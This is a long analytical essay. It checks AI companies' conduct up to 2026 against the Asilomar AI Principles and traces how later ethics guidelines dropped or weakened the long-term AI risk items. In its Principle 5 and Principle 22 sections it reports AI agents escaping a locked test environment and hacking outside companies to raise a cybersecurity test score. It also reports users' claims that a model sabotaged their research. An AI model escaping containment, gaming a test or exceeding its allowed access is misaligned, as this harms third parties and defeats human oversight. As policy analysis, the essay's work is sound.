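Only the last two rows contain a company's promise, and the company could rewrite it. The principles can still be used to judge conduct, because their signatories said publicly that people should develop AI this way. A leader who signed the principles but doesn't follow them is being inconsistent, though the company isn't breaching an agreement.

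Musk had argued against making "new tools for killing people", but in February 2026 ArcaMax carried a report that SpaceX and xAI were competing in a Pentagon contest to develop autonomous drone swarms. Entering such a contest is hard to reconcile with Principle 18, on avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons.

### Principle 5: did the laboratories avoid a race?

Under the Race Avoidance principle, teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Despite the principle's name, a company can try to be first and still comply if it works with its rivals on safety.

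Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual explanation of why this is hard. Suppose two equal laboratories compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful or both cut corners, each has an even chance of winning. If only one cuts corners, it wins. Each laboratory that cuts corners also adds 20 percentage points to the chance of an accident that costs both of them 100. A laboratory can then expect the following:

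| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory is careful | 50 | −20 |
| Laboratory cuts corners | 80 | 10 |

Each company gains 30 more by cutting corners, whatever its rival does. Both therefore cut corners and end up with 10 each, when they could have had 50 each. Signing a principle changes these numbers only through the embarrassment of breaking it. A penalty of more than 30 would remove the incentive to cut corners, provided that somebody could detect it.

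Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 fits this pattern. According to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Anthropic described the change as a pragmatic response to political and competitive changes, and Fortune (2026) reported that it denied giving in to market pressure. Its explanation is partly reasonable, because a careful laboratory with a careless rival gets the worst result in the table. But its rivals can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, no laboratory is careful. A promise to match other companies' safety efforts keeps a company from falling behind them, but it still allows every company to reduce its efforts.

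Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported his view that the two companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety. This is the view of one former employee of both companies.

FLI's own grades show a similar pattern, with some exceptions. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers failed Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral. But Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and OpenAI led on risk assessment, partly because it worked with a range of outside testers. FLI is not a neutral examiner, since it has campaigned against the companies' plans. Mistral replied, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the method penalises companies that publish their models,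 and that it is also risky for a handful of firms to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone.

The best evidence of cooperation is *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of rival companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories argued that competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone, according to The AI Daily Brief. According to SmarterX, they included Amodei, Sutskever and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and OpenAI and Anthropic backed the statement as companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Anca Dragan, who had discussed value alignment with FLI in 2017 and by 2026 led safety at Google DeepMind, also signed.

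This is much closer to Principle 5 than anything the companies had done separately. But it is a request for somebody else to make cooperation possible, and no company agreed in it to slow down. OpenAI did stop for a while that summer, after its agents escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The 2023 letter had not led to such a pause.

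### Principle 22: who controls self-improving AI?

When Principle 22 called for strict controls on self-improving AI in 2017, such systems were hypothetical. In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an account of how its own work had changed. Until 2023 its staff wrote code and documents as people at any technology company did. Chatbots then supplied short snippets, and later coding agents wrote and edited entire files. The company warned that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI.

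Anthropic did not claim that this point had arrived or was inevitable. But AI was already doing part of the work of building its successors, so Principle 22 applies on a broad reading. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that some outsiders doubted the warning. Others wondered about the motive. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares to the public only days earlier. The timing may suggest a commercial motive, but that would not make the warning wrong.

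EM360Tech summarised Anthropic's position as support for a slowdown that would include several leading developers in several countries, with agreed conditions for starting and ending it and someone to check compliance. Anthropic did not offer to stop alone. The compliance checks correspond to the inspections in the table above, which would make a penalty possible. Anthropic also planned to bring in policymakers, researchers and civil society, and wrote that "people outside AI companies should be involved". FLI's critics had asked for similar outside involvement after Asilomar.

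On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and conclude that the company is "not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CAIS also accused Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, weakening its safety policy and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

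Tegmark and Aguirre signed, as did Roman Yampolskiy and Nate Soares, who had both commented on the principles in 2017. So did Émile Torres, a well-known critic of longtermism, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The range of signatories is impressive, but it makes the signatures weaker evidence of shared views. Verdon presumably does not want strict controls on self-improving AI, so he and Yampolskiy can only have agreed that Anthropic should not be trusted with such AI.

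The first of the three charges, even if true, would not show a breach of Principle 22, because a company with strict controls may build self-improving systems and boast about them. Anthropic answered the second charge with the explanation it had given in February, that politics and competition had changed. Neither the first charge nor Anthropic's answer to the second shows whether its controls are strict enough.

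In November 2026 several users complained that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was sabotaging their machine learning research. Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus denied that the company degraded answers while the model was running, but said that it had "limited some AI research skills in training" for its new model, Fable 5.2. Pearl (2026) reports in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* that one example was work on kernels, the low-level code that makes AI run efficiently on its chips. This is a real control measure, and it evidently annoyed paying customers. But it restricts what outsiders can do with the product, while the danger Anthropic described in June was in its own laboratory.

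OpenAI's escaped agents are more worrying. Principle 22 does not strictly cover them, because they were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test and nobody had designed them to improve themselves. But a laboratory that could not keep them inside a locked environment would have had trouble containing a system that the principle did cover. In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees also asked for tools that did not yet exist, so the people best placed to know did not think they had everything they needed to control the pace of automated research. Some of them had signed a principle calling for strict measures nine years earlier.

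## Did later ethics documents leave out the longer-term items?

Most later ethics documents seem to have left out the longer-term items. Governments, companies and research groups published dozens of sets of AI principles in the years after the Asilomar conference, and several teams of researchers compared them. The teams found a great deal about privacy, fairness and transparency and very little about superintelligence or extinction. But few teams looked for the longer-term subjects directly, so nobody knows the exact share of documents that omit those subjects.

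### What the surveys counted

Only one of the main surveys gave AGI a category of its own. In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) checked 27 sets of principles, including the Asilomar list, for ten topics, among them privacy, safety, fairness, and AGI and superintelligence. They chose a few keywords for each topic and used a language model trained on news articles to find words with similar meanings. They counted a topic as covered if any of these words appeared in a document even once. They report that most of the 27 did not cover AGI or superintelligence.

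The other surveys used broader categories. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) sorted the contents of 84 documents into eleven ethical themes, and *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020) applied the same themes to 116 documents for the Council of Europe. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) checked 22 prominent guidelines for 22 issues. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard, 2020) found eight themes in 36 documents. The largest of these surveys, *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa and colleagues, 2022), covered 200 documents.

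| Survey | Documents | Method | Result on AGI, superintelligence or existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 27 | Keyword search for ten topics | Most did not cover AGI or superintelligence |
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Coding by hand, eleven themes | No theme and no count |
| Hagendorff | 22 | Reading for 22 issues | Not among the issues; says no guideline discusses AGI |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Coding by hand, eight themes | No theme of its own |
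| Ienca and Vayena | 116 | The same eleven themes, by hand and by word search | No theme and no count |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | 17 principles, plus a time frame for each document | No principle; three documents classed as long-term |

Corrêa and colleagues come closest to counting how many documents in a large sample cover longer-term items. They classed the documents by time frame: 47% as short-term, 52% as mixed and only three, or 1.5%, as long-term. But the mixed class groups existential risk with effects on jobs and elections, so it could include a report on future unemployment that never mentions superintelligence. The share of documents that deal with existential risk could therefore be anywhere from tiny to about half.

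### Where the categories put superintelligence

Jobin and colleagues describe how they sorted the documents' contents, a process in which a subject can disappear. One researcher attached 3,457 labels to passages in the documents, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped these labels into categories from the ethics literature. Five of the resulting themes appeared in more than half of the 84 documents: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

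Superintelligence is a technology and extinction is a harm, so neither fits easily into a list of ethical values. Among the eleven themes that Jobin and colleagues used, a clause on existential risk would most naturally go under non-maleficence, alongside computer security and bodily injury. They similarly grouped the label "non-subversion" under that theme, which is the name of Asilomar Principle 17, on the power that comes with controlling highly advanced AI. A reader who sees only the eleven themes would not know that any document had raised existential risk.

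Jobin and colleagues made solidarity a theme although it appeared in only six documents, so rarity alone does not explain why long-term risk has no theme. They also list harms that few documents mentioned, including a loss of skills and "radical individualism". They do not list extinction, although their sample included the Asilomar Principles, and Principle 21 covers existential risks. They name sustainability and solidarity as neglected subjects but do not discuss whether long-term risk is another.

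The Council of Europe survey of 116 documents adds less confirmation than its size suggests, because Ienca and Vayena sorted their labels into the earlier study's categories and used software to search for words taken from that study's labels. They looked for gaps and again named sustainability, dignity and solidarity, but a search built on the old categories was unlikely to find a subject that those categories had hidden.

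Fjeld and colleagues include the consideration of long-term effects as a narrower heading under professional responsibility. It covers distant effects of any kind, so it does not show how many documents dealt with superintelligence either.

### A survey that overlooked its own sample

Hagendorff overstated the omission in the 2019 preprint of *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, which covers 21 guidelines. He wrote that "the most striking aspect" of what they left out was that none discussed a malevolent AGI or existential threats. In the final version, which covers one more guideline, he had changed his mind and thought the omission justifiable because AGI was "purely speculative", a common view in 2020 that is much harder to hold in 2026. He still allowed that guidelines could discuss prohibiting some research in this area, since a significant part of the AI community took the danger seriously.

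He still wrote that the guidelines did not discuss AGI. Yet his sample includes the Asilomar list, which has a principle on existential risk and another on superintelligence. It also includes the OpenAI Charter and the Beijing AI Principles, both of which mention AGI by name.

Hagendorff's counting rule does not justify the claim. He ignored isolated mentions, but made an exception for guidelines so short that they consisted entirely of brief mentions. He counted 646 words in the Asilomar list, 441 in the Charter and 766 in the Beijing text. If all three qualify for the exception, AGI would have appeared in as many documents as whistleblower protection, which got its own row in his table. It would also have appeared in more than the hidden costs of AI, such as energy use and poorly paid data work, which he found in two.

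### What a keyword can hide

Hagendorff would have avoided this mistake with a keyword search, because Principle 23 contains the word "superintelligence". But keyword searches also cause errors, and the Asilomar list is a good test because it has a longer-term section and no principle on discrimination.

Zeng and colleagues searched for fairness using words such as "bias", "discrimination" and "prejudice", and their expanded list also included "fair", "fairer" and "unfair". For AGI and superintelligence, they started with only "AGI", "superintelligence" and "super intelligence". The table shows what a search for these words would find in the full Asilomar text, including the research questions under Principle 2.

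| Passage | Subject | Topic that the keywords detect |
|---|---|---|
| A question about making legal systems "more fair and efficient" (Principle 2) | Updating the law | Fairness |
| "Catastrophic or existential risks" (Principle 21) | Disasters up to human extinction | Not AGI or superintelligence |
| Systems that "recursively self-improve" (Principle 22) | Runaway progress in AI | Not AGI or superintelligence |
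| "Superintelligence" (Principle 23) | Who should benefit from it | AGI and superintelligence |

A single adjective in a question about the legal system would thus be enough to mark the Asilomar list as covering fairness, just like the Association for Computing Machinery's principles, which recommend routine tests for discriminatory harm. But four of Asilomar's five longer-term principles contain none of the starting keywords for AGI. If FLI had left out only Principle 23, the search would probably have found nothing on the subject.

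Adding keywords such as "self-improvement" would not solve the problem, because documents use the same words in different senses. Zeng and colleagues point out that the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence uses "self-improvement" for something its human members should strive for. They also give the example of "race", which refers to competition in the Asilomar list but to discrimination against people in the principles of UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions.

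Human readers also disagreed about whether the Asilomar list addresses fairness. Hagendorff marked it as covering "fairness, non-discrimination, justice", a category broad enough to include Principle 15 on sharing wealth. Fjeld and colleagues found their fairness theme in all 36 of their documents, including the Asilomar list. Jobin and colleagues cite the list under privacy and several other headings, but not in their discussion of justice and fairness. The surveys can therefore make the Asilomar text look more concerned with discrimination than it was, and make the longer-term items in other documents harder to see.

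These errors are unlikely to reverse the main finding, because a text about superintelligence would usually contain that word or mention AGI, and most of the 27 documents that Zeng and colleagues searched did neither. The surveys are good evidence that the subject was uncommon, but they don't reliably measure how often it appeared.

### Documents that kept a long-term clause

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, is entirely about AGI, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The company promises to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that would harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. That promise is close to Principle 23, on developing superintelligence for everyone.

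The Charter is much more specific than the Asilomar list about racing. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with another project, and start helping it, if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years. Under Principle 5, development teams should cooperate on safety, but none has to give up the lead. The weakness of OpenAI's promise is that the company itself decides whether a rival's values are good enough.

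OpenAI's Charter has almost nothing from the AI ethics agenda, and no commitment on privacy or discrimination. Hagendorff found only four ethical aspects in it, compared with 12 in the Asilomar list, and put it at the bottom of his ranking. The low score is partly a result of his categories, which gave no credit for AGI, the Charter's main subject. It also reflects a real choice, because OpenAI kept the longer-term items in the Asilomar list and left out most of the ethics items, while most other organisations did the opposite.

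The Beijing AI Principles are a closer successor. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published them in May 2019 with the backing of China's Ministry of Science and Technology. An item on long-term planning encourages continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence, and calls for strategic designs to keep AI beneficial to society and nature. The document also covers privacy, fairness and transparency. It is one of the clearest later attempts to cover both agendas, although participants at Asilomar had worried about how few contacts they had among Chinese researchers.

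The Beijing text may include longer-term items partly because Yi Zeng helped to draft it. About five months earlier, he and his co-authors had noticed that other principles lacked such items, and they ended their survey by recommending long-term strategic design for AGI and superintelligence. The Beijing text is milder than the Asilomar list, however. It encourages research on risks, which does not restrict what a laboratory may build, whereas Asilomar's Principle 22 requires strict control measures for self-improving systems.

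The May 2017 guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, which Clarke reprints, are a stranger exception. Their final rule says that AI must follow the same ethical policies as the Society's members if it is "to become a member or a quasi-member of society". The rule makes little sense for a risk score like COMPAS and seems meant for much more capable machines. But the guidelines do not mention AGI or superintelligence, so a search for those words would miss it.

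### Omission, removal and rejection

Saying that later documents "dropped" the longer-term items suggests that the items were once there and an editor took them out. Removal is evidence that somebody considered an item and decided against it. Omission is weaker evidence of that, because it may mean only that nobody raised the subject.

Many documents in the surveys could not have dropped anything from the Asilomar list, because they predate it or had a narrow purpose. About ten of the 84 that Jobin and colleagues compared came out before 2017. Others cover a single field, including a statement on AI in radiology, a German report on automated driving and a European charter on AI in the courts. Nobody would expect such documents to address recursive self-improvement, so counting its absence as a loss for the catastrophic-risk agenda would be unfair.

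Most of the general documents are also better described as omitting the longer-term items than as cutting them. A company writing its first set of principles had no earlier version to cut them from. It might have used the Asilomar list as a model, but it did not have to copy all of it. Zeng and colleagues warn that a gap in a document may reflect a different emphasis rather than a failure to think about the subject.

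Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, signed the Asilomar Principles, and later in 2017 the company's ethics unit published five principles of its own. They dealt with matters such as social benefit, openness and diversity, and none was about superintelligence. The company was familiar with that subject, but the new principles were meant to guide the unit's research on the social effects of AI, not to revise FLI's list. DeepMind's principles did not include the longer-term items even though Hassabis had signed the Asilomar list, but this does not show that anyone removed them.

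IBM rejected at least part of the longer-term agenda rather than just leaving it out. Its *Principles for the Cognitive Era*, from January 2017, said that "cognitive systems will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency", as quoted by Zeng and colleagues. That view is hard to reconcile with the caution in Principle 19 about AI's limits, although Guruduth Banavar of IBM could still consistently accept that principle, since a system can be extremely useful without having aims of its own. A survey that only checks whether a document covers AGI would group IBM's denial with a hospital code that never mentions the question.

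"Dropped" is therefore a fair description of what happened to the combination of AI ethics and catastrophic risk, which was rare after 2017, but not of how most individual documents were written. To prove that an item was removed, one has to compare a document with an earlier text that contained it. This is possible for the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, written by an expert group for the European Commission, and for the successive versions of IEEE's guidance. The European project AI4People is an intermediate case, because it used the Asilomar list as one of its sources and could choose which parts to keep.

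## Where did the longer-term items disappear in European and international drafting?

In Europe, the longer-term principles lost most of their content in two steps. First a group of experts merged the Asilomar list with five others, and then a larger group negotiated ethics guidelines for the European Commission. Over the same period, the engineers' association IEEE removed a chapter on AGI from its guidance.

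### How AI4People turned 47 principles into five

AI4People was a project launched in February 2018 to lay the foundations for a "Good AI Society" in Europe. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, chaired its committee of 12 experts. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) combined six existing lists of principles because they did not want to write another. The six were the Asilomar Principles, the University of Montreal's declaration on responsible AI, IEEE's general principles, a statement by the European Commission's ethics advisers, a report by a House of Lords committee and the Tenets of the Partnership on AI.

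They first excluded Asilomar's five research principles, which they thought dealt too specifically with the practicalities of developing AI, and five of the Partnership's eight tenets. That left 47 principles to compare. Asilomar supplied 18 of them (38%), more than any two of the other sets together. Five of those 18 were the longer-term principles, about a tenth of the total. Race Avoidance (5), which had appealed to people from both agendas, was one of the excluded research principles.

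The committee then compared the 47 principles with four commonly used in medical ethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy and justice. It found one idea missing from these four, which it called explicability: people should be able to find out how an AI system works and who is responsible for it. Floridi and colleagues concluded that the five principles together "capture the meaning of each of the 47 principles".

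That is too strong a claim for the longer-term principles:

| Asilomar principle | Where it went in AI4People | What it lost |
|---|---|---|
| 19, Capability Caution | Non-maleficence | The advice about assumptions |
| 20, Importance | No separate mention | The call for planning to match a profound change |
| 21, Risks | No separate mention | Existential risk, and effort in line with expected impact |
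| 22, Recursive Self-Improvement | Non-maleficence, as an example of a threat | The requirement for strict controls |
| 23, Common Good | Beneficence | The conditions on developing superintelligence |

Principle 19 changed the most. In the Asilomar list, it advises people on what to assume. Floridi and colleagues describe it as a need for "caution" around "upper limits on future AI capabilities", and put "Capability Caution" in a heading next to privacy and security. Their description omits the word "assumptions", which makes the principle look like a warning against making AI too capable.

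Such a warning may be sensible, and the German critics of the Asilomar list would have liked it. But the participants at Asilomar had not voted for it, and Guruduth Banavar, who wanted no artificial limits on AI's usefulness, might well have refused to sign it. The original advice does not follow from "do no harm" either. A hospital's managers can believe that no machine will ever match a surgeon and still use AI without hurting anybody.

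The AI ethics agenda gained more from the merger. Under justice, the committee combined Asilomar's principles on sharing benefits and wealth with Montreal's call to eliminate all types of discrimination, which filled the largest gap in the Asilomar list. The committee's 20 recommendations include audits for unfair bias, an ombudsperson for complaints about AI and a European oversight agency similar to the one for medicines. None is about AGI, and the closest is a scheme, possibly run with insurers, to deal with "severe risks" in industries that rely heavily on AI.

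### The draft of December 2018

The European Commission appointed its High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG) in June 2018 and asked the 52 members for ethics guidelines. Six months later the group published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018). The draft adopted AI4People's five principles and listed their six sources in a footnote, with Asilomar first.

Under non-maleficence, the group wrote about privacy, discrimination, ideological polarisation and harm to animals, but did not mention capability caution or self-improvement. In less than two years, drafters had shortened Principle 19 from a sentence to a two-word label and then left it out.

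Longer-term concerns nevertheless got into the draft by another route. Its first chapter ended with a list of "critical concerns", and the last of these was a subsection on what might go wrong in the distant future. The group gave three examples and explained each in a footnote:

- Artificial consciousness, meaning AI with subjective experience, could create a great deal of suffering, and people might have to grant such systems rights.
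- Artificial moral agents would reach their own moral conclusions and act on them, which could make it harder to hold people responsible.
- An AGI that improved itself without supervision might lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had built them in carefully.

Only the AGI example corresponds to an Asilomar principle (22). Susan Schneider had found artificial consciousness missing from the Asilomar list.

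Unlike Principle 22, the AGI footnote also gives a reason for strict controls. Each generation of the system would build the next, so a small chance of error would be repeated many times. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing on its values intact, the chance that the original values would survive 100 generations would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. The numbers are only illustrative, and a system might get better at preserving its values as it improved, but careful design at the start would not be enough by itself.

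The group's argument resembled Principle 21. It thought such scenarios might be very improbable but would be very harmful, so it wanted people to keep considering them and "invest resources" in reducing the uncertainty. It admitted that the subsection had been "highly controversial" among its members, who had not agreed on how serious the concerns were, and asked the public for comments.

### What changed by April 2019

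The group published the final version on 8 April 2019, after an open consultation that drew more than 500 comments (European Commission, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, 2019). Nathalie Smuha, the Commission official who coordinated the group, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that AGI and artificial moral agents were "the most blatant example" of a subject on which the comments conflicted, and that the group's members were divided in much the same way.

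The subsection on longer-term concerns survived, but in a much weaker form:

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the document | First chapter, on ethical purpose | Closing section, after examples of AI's benefits |
| Examples in the main text | Artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, self-improving AGI | None |
| Footnotes about the examples | Three, each explaining a danger | One, which lists AGI, superintelligence and others and adds that many people think them unrealistic |
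| Probability of "black swans" (rare events with a huge impact) | Impossible to compute scientifically | Possible to estimate, but with high uncertainty |
| Recommended action | Keep the concerns in view and invest in reducing uncertainty | Keep the concerns in view and assess them regularly |

The most important loss was the draft's explanation of why a self-improving system might be dangerous. The final text only names the longer-term concerns and adds that many people don't believe in them. It doesn't mention recursive self-improvement. The call to invest was also removed, although regular assessments would at least have put the subject back on somebody's agenda.

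The footnote in the final version mentions superintelligence, which the draft's subsection did not. A keyword search like the one Zeng and colleagues used would therefore count both versions as covering the subject and miss the change.

Some early accounts exaggerated the cut. Klöver and Fanta write in *No red lines*, an article on the negotiations published in English by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, that the section had "disappeared completely", though they later quote the footnote. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the expert group, wrote in Der Tagesspiegel that the Guidelines "ignore long-term risks", in a passage reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. In the same article he made the more careful complaint that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks had gone, and a comparison of the two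 texts supports this.

### The missing red lines

The group also weakened its position on uses of AI that Europe should not allow, mostly before it released a public draft. The law firm Freshfields noticed that an earlier, leaked draft had listed "Red Lines", uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". The public draft of December 2018 called these "critical concerns", and the group reported that it could not agree on how serious they were.

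The public draft still had one flat prohibition outside that list. Its passage on citizens' rights said that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government". The final text drops that sentence and accepts scoring where there is a clear justification and the measures are proportionate and fair. It also treats large-scale moral scoring by private companies as a concern, whereas the draft was about public authorities.

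The group gave up less on lethal autonomous weapons. Both versions support the European Parliament's resolution of September 2018, which called for a common and legally binding position on human control of such weapons. The resolution goes further than Asilomar's Principle 18, which opposes only an arms race.

Metzinger was slightly unfair when he told Klöver and Fanta that the final document contained no "non-negotiable ethical principles". According to the final text, some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and developers should not go ahead with a system in its existing form if they can find no ethically acceptable trade-off. But without a list of forbidden uses, a company would have to work out for itself which systems that rules out.

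### Metzinger's account of the negotiations

Metzinger says the group originally gave him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, the job of drafting the red lines. They held several workshops and settled on a list that included autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic identification by facial recognition and AI systems that conceal what they are. Klöver and Fanta report that industry representatives then pressed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, gave a similar account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby group Digitaleurope, as the person who had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

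The group's membership makes this believable. In slides for a panel at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Only four of the 52 were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta included lobby associations and counted 26 industry members, half the group. Metzinger called the result "ethics washing", meaning that ethical debates were organised to delay or replace regulation. But industry was not united, as Bergmann, who worked for a company, helped write the red lines.

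The opposition to the longer-term concerns seems to have come from academics. Klöver and Fanta report that Luciano Floridi and the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to withdraw from the group if those concerns stayed in the document. If so, Metzinger lost two separate disputes, one with companies that did not want binding limits and another with fellow ethicists over the longer-term concerns.

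The report about Dignum and Floridi calls for some caution. Klöver and Fanta based their article on interviews with Metzinger and other members, but do not say who told them about the threat to leave. Smuha confirms that opinions were irreconcilable but, in discussing them, does not mention anyone making such a threat. A paragraph on longer-term concerns stayed in the final text, and Floridi was still a member a month later, so any such threat must have ended in a compromise.

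Floridi defended the Guidelines in May 2019 in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, where he cites Metzinger's newspaper article among the criticisms he wants to answer. He responds to the charge that voluntary guidelines are weak by arguing that ethics can shape future laws and guide people where no law exists yet. Critics also said the Guidelines added little to dozens of similar documents, and he replies that companies had been able to choose whichever principles suited them, whereas Europe now had a single benchmark. These are reasonable answers to the complaint about enforcement, but he does not address the longer-term concerns or the reported threat to withdraw.

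Metzinger was not proud of the compromise but considered it the best document of its kind in the world. His slides praised it as "an excellent first step" but listed AGI and artificial consciousness among the issues it had left unsolved. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared Metzinger's disappointment. The two had worked together on some passages towards the end of the process, but their wording did not appear in the final version.

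### People who had been in both rooms

The group had members who knew the Asilomar text. Francesca Rossi of IBM, one of the Asilomar organisers, served on both the AI4People committee and the HLEG, as did Floridi, Dignum and the roboticist Raja Chatila.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of both FLI and CSER, was also one of the 52 (CSER, *EU Ethics Guidelines published*, 2019). Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin, also from CSER, advised the group. The catastrophic-risk agenda therefore had a representative in the group but still ended up with one paragraph and a disputed footnote. California legislators, by contrast, endorsed all five longer-term principles at once, but they were adopting a finished list and did not have to negotiate its wording.

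### IEEE, the OECD and UNESCO

IEEE is the clearest case of removal. It published the first version of its guidance, *Ethically Aligned Design*, in December 2016 and the second a year later. Both had a chapter on the safety and beneficence of AGI and superintelligence. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Richard Mallah of FLI, both from the catastrophic-risk side, chaired the committee responsible for it. They warned that developers might find it difficult to add safety to an AGI after designing it.

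The March 2019 version, which IEEE called the "First Edition", has no chapter on superintelligence. It also omits the earlier chapters on autonomous weapons and on mixed reality, which blends digital images with a person's surroundings. IEEE had narrowed the book in general, so a dislike of superintelligence cannot fully explain the omission.

AI4People had left out IEEE's AGI chapter while it was still in the document. Floridi and colleagues took only the general principles from IEEE's second version, so their comparison used IEEE as a source on human rights, well-being, accountability, transparency and misuse. This made Asilomar's longer-term principles look more isolated than they were.

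The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in May 2019. They cover inclusive growth, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety and accountability, but do not mention AGI or extinction. When the member governments revised the text in 2024, they added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down an AI system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This provision is broad enough to cover both a self-improving system and a faulty delivery robot.

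UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021. Its members went further than the HLEG on forbidden uses, agreeing that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. They also warned that AI could in the long term challenge people's "special sense of experience and agency". This worry is about how people will see themselves, and someone could share it without believing that AI might kill anyone.

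### What came back in European law

Several of Metzinger's red lines later became law. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans social scoring and, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition in public places. It also requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons, which were also on his list, because it does not apply to military systems.

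The Act also requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can do so. This time the drafting weakened the AI ethics items. Fortune (2025) reported that the first two drafts had treated large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, while the third moved discrimination and threats to democratic processes to a list of risks that companies might consider. The final code of July 2025 leaves discrimination out of the four risks that companies following it must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

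By late 2026, two of the five longer-term principles had partial counterparts in European law. The AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks resembles Principle 21, although the Act does not mention extinction. Principle 22 has a weaker counterpart in a recital, an explanatory passage that is not binding on its own. The recital lists models that copy themselves or train other models as a possible source of systemic risk, but the Act has no separate rule requiring strict controls on them. Principle 19 is reflected only indirectly, in the Commission's power to adjust the technical threshold for the strictest duties as models improve. Principle 20 has no counterpart beyond these general duties. Principle 23 has none at all, so building superintelligence purely for a company's shareholders would not in itself break European law.

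## Why did the longer-term items fall out?

Most ethics documents never had longer-term items, while the European Commission's expert group (HLEG) wrote a subsection on them and then shortened it. These two outcomes may have different causes. The evidence best supports disbelief in AGI as the reason the HLEG shortened its subsection, and the practical purpose of the documents as the reason most never had such items. The evidence is weaker for the make-up of the committees, followed by the ethical frameworks they borrowed and the existence of separate institutions for catastrophic risk. It is weakest for commercial interest, although that explains a good deal about the missing red lines.

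### Disbelief in AGI

Drafters may have left out the longer-term items because they thought AGI unrealistic. Some of them said so at the time, and the subject came back once AGI looked more likely, as we would expect if that were the reason.

IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, presented the company's principles at the World Economic Forum in January 2017. Under the heading "Purpose", IBM denied that its systems would become conscious or independent, and said this position was based on science as well as principle. Guruduth Banavar's view was milder. According to BCS, the British professional body for computing, he wanted people to use narrow AI on today's problems instead of waiting years for machines to catch up with humans.

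Drafters who think AGI is impossible see no reason to include a clause about it, but those who think it is possible but distant can agree to revisit the question later, which is roughly what the HLEG's final text recommends.

Some academics, including Hagendorff, were doubtful too. Luciano Floridi was one of the two members who reportedly threatened to leave the HLEG over the longer-term concerns. He had argued in a 2016 essay for Aeon magazine that true AI was logically possible but utterly implausible.

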